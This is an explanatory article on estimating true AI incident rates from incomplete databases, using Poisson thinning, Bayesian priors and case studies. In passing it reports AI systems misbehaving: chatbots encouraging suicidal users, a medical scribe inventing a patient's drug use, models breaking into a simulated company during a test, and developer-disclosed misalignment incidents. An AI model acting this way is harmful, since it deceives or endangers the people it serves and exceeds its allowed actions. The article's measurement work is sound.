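# Correcting AI incident counts for underreporting, missed detection and selective disclosure

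## How AI incidents are recorded, and where they are lost

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Examples include a robotaxi hitting a cyclist, a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user, and a lawyer filing a brief full of cases that a language model made up. Volunteers, researchers and international bodies collect incidents in public databases, and people who want to know how dangerous AI is often start from the counts. But the databases miss incidents that nobody notices, and others that people witness but don't report. A few entries duplicate others or describe events in which AI played no real part. Using a count as evidence about risk therefore requires estimating how many incidents actually happened, which takes some understanding of how events get recorded.

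### Six filters

An AI medical scribe is software that listens to a doctor and a patient and drafts the note of the appointment. Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, agreed to the use of one at her first visit to a urologist, and it falsely wrote in her record that she used psychedelic mushrooms. The Australian broadcaster ABC published her story on 14 August 2026. Five weeks later, the case appeared as Incident 1695 on the front page of the AI Incident Database, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*.

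*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel of six filters between an incident and a public database. An AI scribe's error in a patient's file has to pass through all six, so the database may not show how many other patients have similar errors in their files.

The first filter is detection. A patient who never asks for her notes will not see the drug habit that the software invented, and the doctor who signed the note may not remember the conversation well enough to object. The second is attribution, because whoever spots the error has to recognise it as a failure of the software and not as the doctor's slip. Then somebody has to write the problem down, and the written trace has to survive. Mengesha and colleagues call this filter "recording", in the narrow sense of making a record of the harm. If a clinic corrects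 the note and overwrites the draft, no trace of the error remains.

The fourth filter is disclosure. The complaint has to reach someone who will report it, such as a journalist or a regulator. A database then has to capture the report, which is more likely if it appears on a national broadcaster's website than in a local paper in a language few of the contributors read. Last, the report has to fall within the database's scope, and many submissions do not. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of "issues" that the AI Incident Database had built up by the end of 2022 and that did not meet its criteria for an incident.

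Moderate losses at each of the six filters can add up to a large total loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each filter lets 70% of incidents through. Of 100 false entries, 70 remain after the first filter, then 49, 34, 24, 17 and finally about 12. The recording probability, p, is the chance that an incident gets through every filter, which here is about 12%. If each filter let 90% through, p would be 53%, and at 50% it would be under 2%. A single bad filter is enough to make p low. If five filters let 95% through and one lets 5% through, p is about 4%, and it could not exceed 5% even if the other five let everything through.

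For the multiplication to work, the 70% at the fourth filter must be 70% of the incidents that got past the first three. A disclosure rate from a survey of clinics that keep careful error logs applies to a different set of incidents, so using it here can give a badly wrong answer.

### The public databases

Research on AI incidents often refers to three public records, which differ in who contributes to them and what they accept.

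Volunteers submit mostly news articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to accept. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors pass on articles they have read rather than searching for incidents. An *alleged* harm is enough for entry, and so is a near miss, an event that could have become an incident but did not. The editors do not claim that the database is complete. On their page *Initial Collection Methodology*, they tell readers to regard the contents as "public incidents", because no law requires anyone to report failures of intelligent systems as US airlines must report theirs. In late September 2026, the newest incident on the front page was number 1697.

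The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a much larger and mostly automated record, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models sort clusters of news articles about the same event into incidents, hazards and everything else. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and in practice the category is broad. The entries dated 1 December 2026 include a former OpenAI researcher's warning about a collapse in asset prices and a plan to put a data centre into orbit. One entry labelled as an incident combines real break-ins to Canadian government networks with a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company. The monitor held about 19,533 incidents and hazards at the start of December, some 600 more than three weeks earlier. Mengesha and colleagues found 14,530 earlier in the year, of which 9,218 were incidents.

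The third is the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). According to the OECD's catalogue entry, *AIAAIC Repository*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and has since become an open public resource. Its curators compile it by hand and include controversies as well as incidents. Its definition of an incident, as given in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), requires that the event "becomes public", so it excludes events that stay private.

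Nobody seems to publish a current total for AIAAIC alone, but a rough estimate is possible. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined all three databases as of early September 2026, removing hazards and merging duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents since January 2016, of which 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC together and 6,129 appeared only in the OECD monitor. The AI Incident Database had issued fewer than 1,700 incident numbers by then, so AIAAIC must account for well over a thousand of the 2,872.

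The number of AI incidents on record is about 1,700, 9,000 or 19,500, depending on the record and what counts as an incident. The three records are less independent than their different methods suggest, because they all rely mainly on news reports. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found between 1 and 58 reports behind each entry in the AI Incident Database. Under the database's guide, editors therefore treat reports as evidence and assign incident numbers only to the events themselves.

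Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that counts for past years also keep changing. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife. The local television station had reported his arrest almost four years earlier, in October 2022. In any chart that ends with last year, the count for that year is provisional because contributors are still adding incidents to it.

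### Which harms get into the record

The databases are small samples of all incidents, and they are biased because p, the chance of inclusion, depends on the kind of incident. Mengesha and colleagues rank incidents by this chance. Sudden, dramatic, obviously AI-related harms to English speakers with the means to complain rank near the top, such as a chatbot's shocking statement that goes viral or a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. The middle includes algorithmic bias that comes out through lawsuits, and terrorism-related incidents that governments hush up. Slow, diffuse harms rank lowest. In their example, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

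Some harms would not fit into an incident database even if everybody knew about them. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* rates the severity of entries in the AI Incident Database one at a time, so it leaves out harms that build up over many events, such as labour displacement.

Differences in the chance of passing each filter compound. If there are 100 severe incidents with a 90% chance of passing each of six filters, and 100 mild ones with a 50% chance, about 53 severe incidents and one or two mild ones will reach the record. A reader of that record would conclude that 97% of AI incidents are severe, when only half are. The record would also contain 27% of all incidents, whereas it would contain 12% if every incident had the average 70% chance at each filter. The average pass rate is therefore not enough to work out what is missing.

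For chatbot incidents, p can be very low. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in 2025 there were about 4 million conversations in which a US user sought support over suicide or self-harm and the AI system encouraged the idea or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for that year, of which three were reports of safety tests and three were composite stories about many users at once. Such conversations are hardly ever recorded unless they lead to a death or a lawsuit.

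Coverage is patchy even for robotaxis, which are among the most visible AI systems. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared those reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. They found at most 4 incidents a month in the database and as many as 22 in the state's files, and the two monthly counts were barely correlated (0.12). Some of the gap is surely minor collisions that the database misses because no newspaper would report them.

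Incident counts also depend on who is looking. At least 15 of the 148 incident numbers that the AI Incident Database issued between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of manipulated election videos prompted a closer look at the local press, and then a search back through older coverage. One person's interest in Kosovo made incidents there more likely to be recorded, and Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of frequency.

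### Unnoticed, unreported, unpublished

It helps to regroup the filters by who failed to do what, because the remedies are different.

An incident may go unnoticed if the false drug habit stays in the file and neither the patient nor the doctor ever reads that line again. Clinics can't report an error that no one has seen, even if the law requires them to report errors. Finding such errors takes more checking, through audits, second readers and patients who read their own notes. The detection probability is the chance that someone notices an incident and recognises it as one, and it covers the first two of the six filters.

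Sometimes a person notices an incident but does not report it, as when the doctor fixes the note and moves on to the next patient. The chance that a detected incident gets reported to a given record is the reporting probability, and for AI companies it looks very low. Of 1,901 incidents involving companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Allmendinger and colleagues found that the company itself had reported fewer than 2%. The AI Incident Database began collecting official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and Richards and colleagues found a response for only 5.8% of new incidents. Existing legal duties to report are narrow, and the reports go to authorities, not the public. Voluntary reports do not give a reliable rate either. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) cites NASA's caveat that the voluntary aviation safety reports it collects cannot show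 the total frequency of events or a stable trend.

Developers sometimes publish only some of the incidents they have recorded. In mid-September 2026 OpenAI announced a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer intended, and revealed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). OpenAI then spoke of "dozens". On 26 September the news site Axios put the number of incidents with AI agents, at OpenAI and elsewhere, in the tens of thousands (Marcus, 2026, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*). Most of these had no known real-world harm, so part of the gap may come from different definitions of an incident.

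Selective publication, however, is a different problem from underreporting. The content of an error only partly explains why a busy doctor forgets to report it, but it may be the whole reason a company picks six particular cases to publish. The company might choose the worst cases to look candid, or it might choose the mildest. Outsiders can't tell which, so they don't know in which direction to correct for the selection.

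### What a rising count mixes together

Stanford University's AI Index, which draws on the AI Incident Database, counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites these figures as evidence of accelerating harm. They may show this, but Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues both object that a raw count combines three quantities.

Exposure, E, is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. For scribes it might be the number of notes, say 10 million a year. The true rate, λ, is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, whether or not anyone records them. At 20 harmful false entries per million notes, there would be 200 incidents a year. If p is 10%, about 20 of the 200 will reach the record.

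The next year, the database records 40 incidents, twice as many as before. Doctors may have used AI scribes twice as much, the incident rate per note may have doubled, or newspapers may have reported twice the share of incidents. The count could also double while the scribes become much safer per note, although headlines about the database would suggest the opposite. If use triples to 30 million notes while the incident rate halves, there are 300 incidents, and the share recorded, p, only has to rise from 10% to a little over 13% for the count to double.

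Something like this may have happened with chatbots and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published figures and traffic data to estimate that US users had about 4 million conversations seeking support over suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number with a harmful response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, a factor of 1.7, but the share with one fell from 60% to about 33%. Over the same two years, the matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12.

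The estimate may be unreliable because it applies OpenAI's numbers to every other company's chatbots, including companion apps popular with teenagers, and relies on OpenAI's own grading of which responses are bad. When Mengesha and colleagues added rough error margins, the conclusion "more use, less harm per use" received only 59% of the weight, and most of the rest went to "cannot tell". But even a rough estimate of exposure shows that the jump from 2 to 12 does not mean chatbots became six times as dangerous.

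The growth of the AI Incident Database is ambiguous in the same way. It issued 108 new incident numbers from November 2025 to January 2026 by Atherton's count, then 109 in Atherton's next roundup, then the 148 that include the Kosovo search. The OECD notes on its monitor's front page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That comparison partly corrects for media attention but not for use, because the number of articles about AI is a poor measure of how often people use it.

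### Chance, likelihood and belief

Counts also move by luck, and small counts move a lot. The standard description is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently of each other at a steady average rate. If the average is μ, the probability of exactly y events is

P(y) = μ^y · e^(−μ) / y!

Suppose a hospital's AI scribe drafts 10,000 notes a year and makes an average of three harmful false entries in them. The hospital will have exactly three in 22% of years, none in 5%, and six or more in 8%. The count can therefore rise from three to six by chance, even if the underlying error rate hasn't changed. These percentages assume that errors occur independently. If one bad software update corrupts fifty notes in an afternoon, the real counts will vary more widely than they would under that assumption.

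The Poisson formula gives the probability of a count when the rate is known. A risk analyst knows the count and has to infer the rate. To do this, the analyst uses the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded data under a given value of the rate. Suppose the hospital's managers think the rate is either 1 or 3 per 10,000 notes, and an auditor who reads all 10,000 and misses nothing finds one false entry. Under the Poisson formula, that result has a probability of 37% if the rate is 1 and 15% if it is 3, so the audit favours the lower rate by about two and a half to one.

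Whether the managers should now believe the lower rate depends on what they thought before the audit. The prior is the probability distribution over the possible rates before seeing the data. If other hospitals have had bad experiences with the same scribe, the prior might be 80% for the higher rate and 20% for the lower. To get the posterior, the distribution after seeing the data, the managers multiply each prior probability by its likelihood and rescale the results to add up to 100%. This gives 62% for the higher rate and 38% for the lower. The audit has nearly doubled the probability of the lower rate, but the higher rate is still more likely.

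The reasoning above assumed an auditor who misses nothing. Suppose instead that a false entry is recorded only if it passes six filters, and that its probability of passing all six is p = 0.12. The probability of exactly one recorded case would then be 11% under the lower rate and 25% under the higher, so the same count of one would be evidence for the higher rate.

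## Turning an incomplete count into a likelihood

The last calculation for the hospital treated a record that catches 12% of false entries as a complete record at a hospital with 12% as many of them, so the average counts of 1 and 3 became 0.12 and 0.36. This shortcut is exact if incidents happen independently and enter the record independently. A short proof of this also shows the main difficulty with incomplete counts, which is that no amount of counting can reveal how incomplete they are.

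### Thinning a Poisson count

Suppose the true number of incidents, n, follows a Poisson distribution with mean Eλ (exposure times the true rate), and each incident has the same chance p of entering the record, whatever happens to the others. For a given n, the recorded count y then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Nobody knows n, so the probability of y is a sum over every n that could have produced it:

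P(y) = Σ [e^(−Eλ) · (Eλ)^n / n!] · [n! / (y! (n−y)!)] · p^y · (1−p)^(n−y), for n = y, y+1, y+2, ...

The two n! terms cancel. Write k for the number of missing incidents, n − y, and move everything that doesn't involve k in front of the sum:

P(y) = e^(−Eλ) · (Eλp)^y / y! · Σ (Eλ(1−p))^k / k!, for k = 0, 1, 2, ...

The remaining sum is the standard series for e^(Eλ(1−p)). It cancels part of e^(−Eλ) and leaves

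P(y) = (Eλp)^y · e^(−Eλp) / y!

The counted incidents follow a Poisson distribution with mean Eλp, and the missing incidents follow one with mean Eλ(1−p). Statisticians call this thinning. Sarabia and Shahtahmassebi set out the same model in *Bayesian Estimation of Incomplete Data Using Conditionally Specified Priors* (2015) and credit it to Moreno and Girón (1998).

Suppose a register records 12 incidents over 100 units of exposure, where a unit might be a million medical notes. The naive rate is 12/100 = 0.12 per unit. If the register includes one incident in five (p = 0.2), the best estimate of the true rate is 0.12/0.2 = 0.6 per unit, or about 60 incidents, 48 of them missing from the register. The estimate would be 2.4 at p = 0.05 and 0.24 at p = 0.5. If an analyst knows only that p is between 0.05 and 0.5, the true rate therefore has a tenfold range, before allowing for chance.

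### Why more counting does not help

The count cannot narrow that range because the likelihood depends on λ and p only through their product. In statistical terms, only the product is identified. For example, a rate of 2.4 with p = 0.05, a rate of 0.6 with p = 0.2 and a rate of 0.24 with p = 0.5 all predict an average of 12 recorded incidents, and under each the probability of recording exactly 12 is 11.4%.

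Keeping the register open for longer does not separate λ from p. Over several periods with the same λ and p, the likelihood is proportional to (λp)^(total count) · e^(−λp · total exposure), which depends on λ and p only through their product. After 1,200 incidents in 10,000 units, an analyst would know λp to within a few per cent, but would know no more than before about whether the register misses half of all incidents or 95% of them.

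Researchers have used the timing of reports to estimate how many disease cases go unreported. Their models assume that part of this week's cases carry over from last week's. *Comment on "Under-reported data analysis with INAR-hidden Markov chains"* (2018) shows that this method works only if the carry-over lasts exactly one period. If the carry-over can fade gradually over several periods, a series with constant underreporting looks the same as a complete series with longer-lasting carry-over.

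An unknown p is less of a problem when comparing groups, because it cancels if it is the same in both. Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues relied on this in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2015), which analysed 10,624 reports about surgical robots filed with the US Food and Drug Administration. They treated the reported numbers as lower bounds. To compare types of surgery, they assumed that few injuries and deaths go unreported and that the share does not depend on the type of operation, since manufacturers have a legal duty to report them. They found 52.2 reported deaths per 100,000 procedures in a group made up mainly of heart, chest, head and neck operations, against 5.7 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. For reporting alone to explain that gap, deaths in the first group would have to be about nine times as likely to reach the database, which is hard to believe. Differences in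 reporting could more easily explain a gap of 20%.

### Putting a prior on p

To get the rate from the product, an analyst needs information about p from outside the count. Fuller records, overlapping lists and planted errors can all provide some. This information rarely narrows p to a single number, so it is natural to use it as a prior distribution for p.

The Beta distribution is the usual choice for a probability. It covers values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, c and d. Its mean is c/(c + d), and it gets narrower as c and d grow. Beta(4, 16) has a mean of 0.2 and puts 90% of its weight between 7.5% and 36%. This is roughly what someone might believe after tracing 20 known incidents and finding 4 in the register.

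The usual prior for the rate λ is a Gamma distribution, which covers all positive numbers and has a shape a and a rate parameter b. When p is known, the posterior is easy to find because multiplying this prior by the likelihood of 12 incidents in 100 units gives another Gamma distribution, with shape a + 12 and rate parameter b + 100p. When p is uncertain, the analyst averages these Gamma distributions over the plausible values of p. Setting both a and b to 0.01 makes the prior so spread out that it hardly affects the answer.

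The table gives the resulting 90% intervals for the true rate. In the second and third rows, the register covers ten times and a hundred times as much exposure, and incidents arrive at the same pace.

| Exposure | Recorded incidents | True rate if p is exactly 0.2 | True rate if p follows Beta(4, 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.35 to 0.91 | 0.27 to 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 120 | 0.51 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 1.6 |
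| 10,000 | 1,200 | 0.57 to 0.63 | 0.33 to 1.6 |

The interval keeps shrinking if p is known, but if p is uncertain it shrinks a little and then stops, because by then the product is almost exactly 0.12 and all the remaining uncertainty comes from p. The limits in the last row are 0.12/0.36 and 0.12/0.075.

This is a general feature of models in which the data inform some parameters and not others. *Issues of parameterization and computation for posterior inference in partially identified models* (2024) describes how to rewrite such a model to separate the two kinds of parameter. Here the product λp would be in the first group and p in the second. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) points out that, once the first group is known, the posterior for the second is the same as the prior for any dataset. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*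 (2016) finds the same split for very large samples, where the data determine a region and the prior determines how the posterior is distributed within it.

The average of the posterior also matters because expected losses depend on it. With Beta(4, 16), the average rate is about 0.76, whereas dividing 0.12 by the average p gives 0.6. The two differ because errors in p do not cancel out when p is in the denominator. For example, if p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the rate is either 1.2 or 0.4, which average 0.8. For a Beta(c, d) prior, the average of 1/p is (c + d − 1)/(c − 1), which is 19/3, or about 6.3, for Beta(4, 16).

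That formula breaks down at c = 1. This case includes the uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1), which treats every p from 0 to 1 as equally likely and can seem the right choice for someone who knows nothing about p. It puts enough weight on tiny values of p to make the average rate infinite. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) recounts this result, which goes back to Moreno and Girón, as the reason to use informative priors. The median stays finite, so an analyst who reports only medians may not notice the problem.

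With a more informative prior on λ, the analyst can learn something about p, though only indirectly. Suppose experience elsewhere suggests a rate of around 0.4, expressed as a Gamma prior with shape 4 and rate parameter 10. Together with an average p of 0.20, this predicts 8 recorded incidents. The register has 12, so the posterior mean of λ rises from 0.40 to 0.49 and that of p from 0.20 to 0.24. How the increase is split between them depends entirely on how firmly the analyst held each prior. Sarabia and Shahtahmassebi propose a flexible joint prior with eleven adjustable parameters, but the data change only three of them, however many counts are collected.

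Bradshaw and Blei's own application shows how much the conclusion can depend on such a split. US colleges must publish the number of sexual assaults reported on their campuses, and the total grew by nearly 50% from 2014 to 2018 while the student population barely changed. Either more assaults happened or more students reported them. Bradshaw and Blei set priors on both the assault rate and the reporting rate using a national crime survey, which also asks about crimes that victims did not report to the police. They concluded that reporting rates had probably risen, but their priors favor that conclusion. In the model, a school's assault rate typically changes by about 10% from year to year, while a typical change in reporting can alter the number of reports by more than 40%. The same survey put the rate of assault among 18- to 20-year-olds at 3.2 per 1,000 in 2015 and 10.1 in 2018. Those estimates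 are noisy, but they leave open the possibility that a good part of the rise in reports came from an increase in assaults.

### Where the simple model fails

The thinned Poisson model assumes a single rate, a single p and full independence. AI incidents violate all three assumptions, and some violations matter more than others.

**Overdispersed counts.** True rates change from month to month as developers update models and users find new uses for them, so counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. The standard replacement is the negative binomial distribution, which adds a dispersion parameter, θ. If its mean is μ, its variance is μ + μ²/θ. With μ = 12 and θ = 4, the variance is 48 instead of 12, and the standard deviation doubles from about 3.5 to about 7. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2019), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, note that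 thinning a negative binomial true count with mean μ gives a recorded count that is also negative binomial, with mean pμ and the same θ. The extra variation therefore carries no information about p either.

Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, applied a model of this type to AI. They used three language models to sort 6,639 labelled incidents, most of them from databases of software vulnerabilities, into 20 categories of security risk. The recording probability in their model is recall, the share of the true cases in a category that the sorting finds. For 16 of the 20 categories, they had no direct measurement of recall among incidents from news stories, so they used a Beta(1, 101) prior, with a mean of about 1%. That prior has 90% of its weight between 0.05% and 2.9%, which corresponds to a correction factor between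 34 and about 2,000. The final ranks are therefore imprecise, with some categories spanning ten or more places. Even these wide intervals cover only the last filter, the sorting of incidents already in the databases, because the model has no term for incidents that never reached them.

**Recording that depends on circumstances.** If p varies from place to place or year to year, an analyst can model the variation with two regressions:

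log λ = α₀ + α₁x and log(p/(1−p)) = β₀ + β₁w

Here x affects how often incidents happen, such as task difficulty, and w affects only whether they get recorded, such as the number of local journalists. This is the Poisson-logistic or "Pogit" model. It can estimate how p differs between places, but it still cannot identify the overall level, β₀. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) addresses the model's limitations by constraining the estimation, which is another way to bring in outside information.

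The estimate then depends on putting each variable in the right equation. Abraham and colleagues measured exposure by the popularity of the eight main deepfake repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and discounted older interest with a half-life of two years. They used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust the number of deepfake incidents for media attention. But people may also search for deepfakes because deepfake fraud is getting worse, in which case the adjustment removes part of the real increase. Abraham and colleagues conclude that such models are inadequate for determining risk and should only inform a panel of experts.

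Attention can raise or lower p as a technology spreads. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which uses the AI Incident Database to build an index of incidents for insurers, reports that public interest in AI brings in more reports as usage grows, but individual incidents also become too routine to be news. It describes the second effect as probably much stronger. If so, assuming a constant p would make AI look safer every year than it is.

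The reports themselves contain information about p in one case, when several people can report the same incident. The first report establishes that the incident happened, and the repeats show how fast reports come in, which a bare count does not record. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) proves that these repeats identify the reporting rate under reasonable conditions.

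Suppose 8 of the 12 recorded incidents are severe and 4 are mild, and that the register includes 80% of severe incidents but only 5% of mild ones. The corrected counts are 10 severe and 80 mild incidents. Applying p = 0.2 to both classes would give 40 severe and 20 mild, four times the correct number of severe incidents and a quarter of the correct number of mild ones. The thinned Poisson model still holds within each severity class, so the remedy is to correct the classes separately. An overall p is usable only if it weights the classes by their true frequencies, which the analyst is trying to find out.

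The surgical robots may be an example. The number of adverse events per 100,000 procedures averaged about 550 from 2004 to 2011 and reached about 1,000 in 2013, while the rate of injuries and deaths stayed close to its average of 83. Malfunctions may have become more common without hurting more patients, or manufacturers may have begun to report minor ones they used to ignore. Alemzadeh and colleagues allowed for the second possibility by comparing specialties over the whole period instead of year by year.

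Incidents often enter a register in clusters. A journalist who finds one victim of a faulty benefits algorithm looks for others, and the Kosovo search added a batch of cases to the AI Incident Database. If the 12 incidents came from three stories of four victims each, and each story would have been published whole or not at all, the register contains only three independent events. With p known to be 0.2, the 90% interval for the true rate then widens from 0.35–0.91 to about 0.16–1.3.

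If each incident in a cluster has its own chance p of being noticed, larger clusters are more likely to leave at least one trace. At p = 0.2, a cluster of four does so 59% of the time, against 20% for an isolated incident. A register will then contain signs of most large failures while missing most of the people affected. Analysts therefore need to decide whether they are counting failures or victims before they fit a model.

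### Tuberculosis in Brazil

The best worked example of these methods is a study of tuberculosis in Brazil, where doctors must report the disease by law. Stoner and colleagues analysed annual case counts for 557 regions from 2012 to 2014. Some cases never reached the national system, and no region's count was known to be complete.

In their hierarchical model, each region has its own true rate and recording probability, but the regions share the parameters that govern them. The true rate depends on population, unemployment, urbanisation, crowding in homes, the indigenous share of the population, and a term that makes neighbouring regions resemble each other. The recording probability depends on how many patients start treatment within a day, a proxy for how well the local health service tracks the disease. This structure helps to compare regions but doesn't determine the overall level of detection.

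Stoner and colleagues based their prior for the detection rate in a region with average treatment times on estimates from the World Health Organization. Using inventory studies, which match separate lists of patients, the WHO had estimated that Brazil detected 91% of cases in 2012 (95% interval 78–100%), 84% in 2013 (73–99%) and 87% in 2014 (75–100%). Stoner and colleagues combined these estimates on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1−p)), which gave a mean of 2, equivalent to 88% detection, and a standard deviation of 0.4.

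They then deliberately made the prior less precise. In simulations with known true counts, they varied the prior and checked how often the model's 95% intervals contained the truth. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the intervals began to miss too often when the prior mean was off by more than about 0.5 on the log-odds scale, which is the difference between 88% and 82% detection. They chose 0.6, which allows average detection to be anywhere from about 70% to 96%.

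The model estimated that tens of thousands of cases may have gone unreported each year. A case was about two-thirds as likely to be recorded in regions where fewer than 10% of patients started treatment within a day as in regions where more than 90% did. These regional differences showed the health ministry where to spend money on surveillance, which a single national correction factor could not have done.

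In the simulations, putting the recording variable in the equation for the true rate, and the true-rate variable in the equation for recording, gave worse estimates than leaving both out. Stoner and colleagues advise omitting a variable if there is real doubt about which equation it belongs in. They also found that adding some fully recorded counts reduced the error more than tightening the prior did.

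Ordinary checks of fit would not have caught a bad prior, because halving every recording probability and doubling every rate would have left the predicted counts unchanged. The model's 95% intervals contained 99.6% of the recorded counts, which is reassuring only about the regional patterns.

Correcting an AI register would be much harder. When the detection probability p is between 70% and 96%, the correction multiplies the count by 1.04 to 1.4, so a mediocre prior adds limited error. The multiplier would range from 2 to 20 if p were between 5% and 50%. Most AI harms also have no equivalent of the World Health Organization's estimates.

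Knowing p for only the best-recorded part of the data may be enough. In *A Bayesian nonparametric approach to correct for underreporting in count data*, Arima, Polettini and colleagues (2024) estimated cases of chronic kidney disease in 258 municipalities in the Italian region of Apulia. They assumed that the municipalities with the best records recorded 90–100% of cases and the others 30–90%, and their model used an indicator of data quality to help sort the municipalities into groups. This works because kidney disease follows similar patterns in neighbouring towns, so the well-recorded ones show roughly what to expect in the rest. Robotaxi collision data from California might similarly help estimate robotaxi collisions in a state with weaker reporting rules, but would be of very little use for estimating chatbot incidents.

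### Inside an AI risk model

Most quantitative models of AI risk do not start from incident counts. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break a risk such as AI-assisted hacking into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step of an attack, and the damage done. Experts estimate each quantity and their uncertainty about it. The researchers fit Beta or closely related distributions to these estimates, then sample from them thousands of times to get a distribution of total harm. They considered AI incident reports too scarce to use as indicators at the time, but expected such models to incorporate them as more data become available.

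A corrected count can be used to check such a model. Multiplying attackers, attempts and success rates gives the expected number of successful attacks, Eλ, and multiplying that by p gives the number expected in a register. Suppose experts expect 50 groups to make 4 attempts each in a year, with a 30% chance of success. That makes 60 successful attacks. If the register has 12, an analyst who forgets about p might cut the success rate from 30% to 6%. But if the register catches only a fifth of successful attacks, 12 is the number the experts' estimates imply.

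The identification problem remains and gets worse, because the count now constrains only the product of four factors. A low count could mean fewer attackers, fewer attempts, more failures or poorer recording. The count can still rule out some combinations of these factors. Murray and colleagues, for example, suggest reviewing a model that predicts ten times the usual damage if yearly estimates of harm show no change. This is a good test as long as harm is measured consistently. If p fell from 20% to 4% over the same period, a tenfold increase in attacks would only double the count.

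A guess about p can reverse what a count seems to show. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) gives the example of a bank that uses AI to decide 1,000 loan applications a month, with a technical failure in 3% of decisions. With almost no human oversight, 85% of these failures lead to harm, or 25.5 incidents a month, while human review lowers the share to 15%, or 4.5 incidents. Suppose an outside register shows five incidents in a month, and a regulator wants to know whether the bank's reviewers are doing their job.

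If the register is complete, five incidents favour working review by more than 200,000 to one. If it records only 20% of incidents, the expected count is 5.1 with absent review and 0.9 with working review, so five incidents favour absent review by nearly 90 to one. The count switches from favouring absent review to favouring working review as p, the share of incidents recorded, rises above 41%. A regulator who has no idea whether p is above or below that figure learns almost nothing about the bank from the count.

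Fixing p at a single value overstates the evidence, even if that value is right on average. Replacing p = 0.2 with the Beta(4, 16) prior, which has the same mean, reduces the odds from almost 90 to one to about 28 to one. For the 12-event register, the chance that the true rate exceeds 0.91 is 5% with p fixed at 0.2 and about 25% with the Beta prior. A company that used the 5% figure to buy insurance or set a safety threshold would underestimate its risk.

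If the guess for p is wrong, more data narrow the interval around the wrong rate. Suppose the register catches 10% of incidents and the true rate is 1.2, but the analyst has fixed p at 0.2. After 12 recorded incidents, the analyst's 90% interval is 0.35 to 0.91, which excludes the true rate but is still visibly wide. After 1,200, it is 0.57 to 0.63. To avoid this in a simulation like that of Murray and colleagues, the analyst can draw a new p for each run, draw λ from the Gamma distribution for that p, and use both values in the rest of the model for that run.

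## Duplicates, false reports and wrong attribution

Some records in a register repeat an incident that it already contains, and others describe events that harmed nobody or that AI didn't cause. Dividing a count by p can only make it larger, so these records need a separate correction.

To study chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for harmful chatbot responses in 2025 and found 77 matches. Many were duplicates or composite stories, which describe a general pattern instead of one event. After removing these, they had three individual cases involving four harms in total. The matches for 2024 fell from eight to one.

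The monitor's raw matches grew almost tenfold from 2024 to 2025, while the cleaned cases rose from one to three. The AI Incident Database shows a similar gap, with matching entries rising from 2 to 12 but those about individual people rising only from 2 to 6. The error in the monitor's raw counts doesn't cancel out of the year-to-year comparison because its rate changed. One in eight matches was a distinct case in 2024, but only about one in 26 was in 2025.

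Mengesha and colleagues also tried counting harms instead of entries, using a language model to estimate how many harms each entry described. For the AI Incident Database, the total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two composite entries account for almost all of the increase. One covered OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other covered a review of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms. OpenAI's figure is useful as an estimate of how common such conversations are, but adding it to a count of known cases mixes an estimate for all its users with individually recorded cases.

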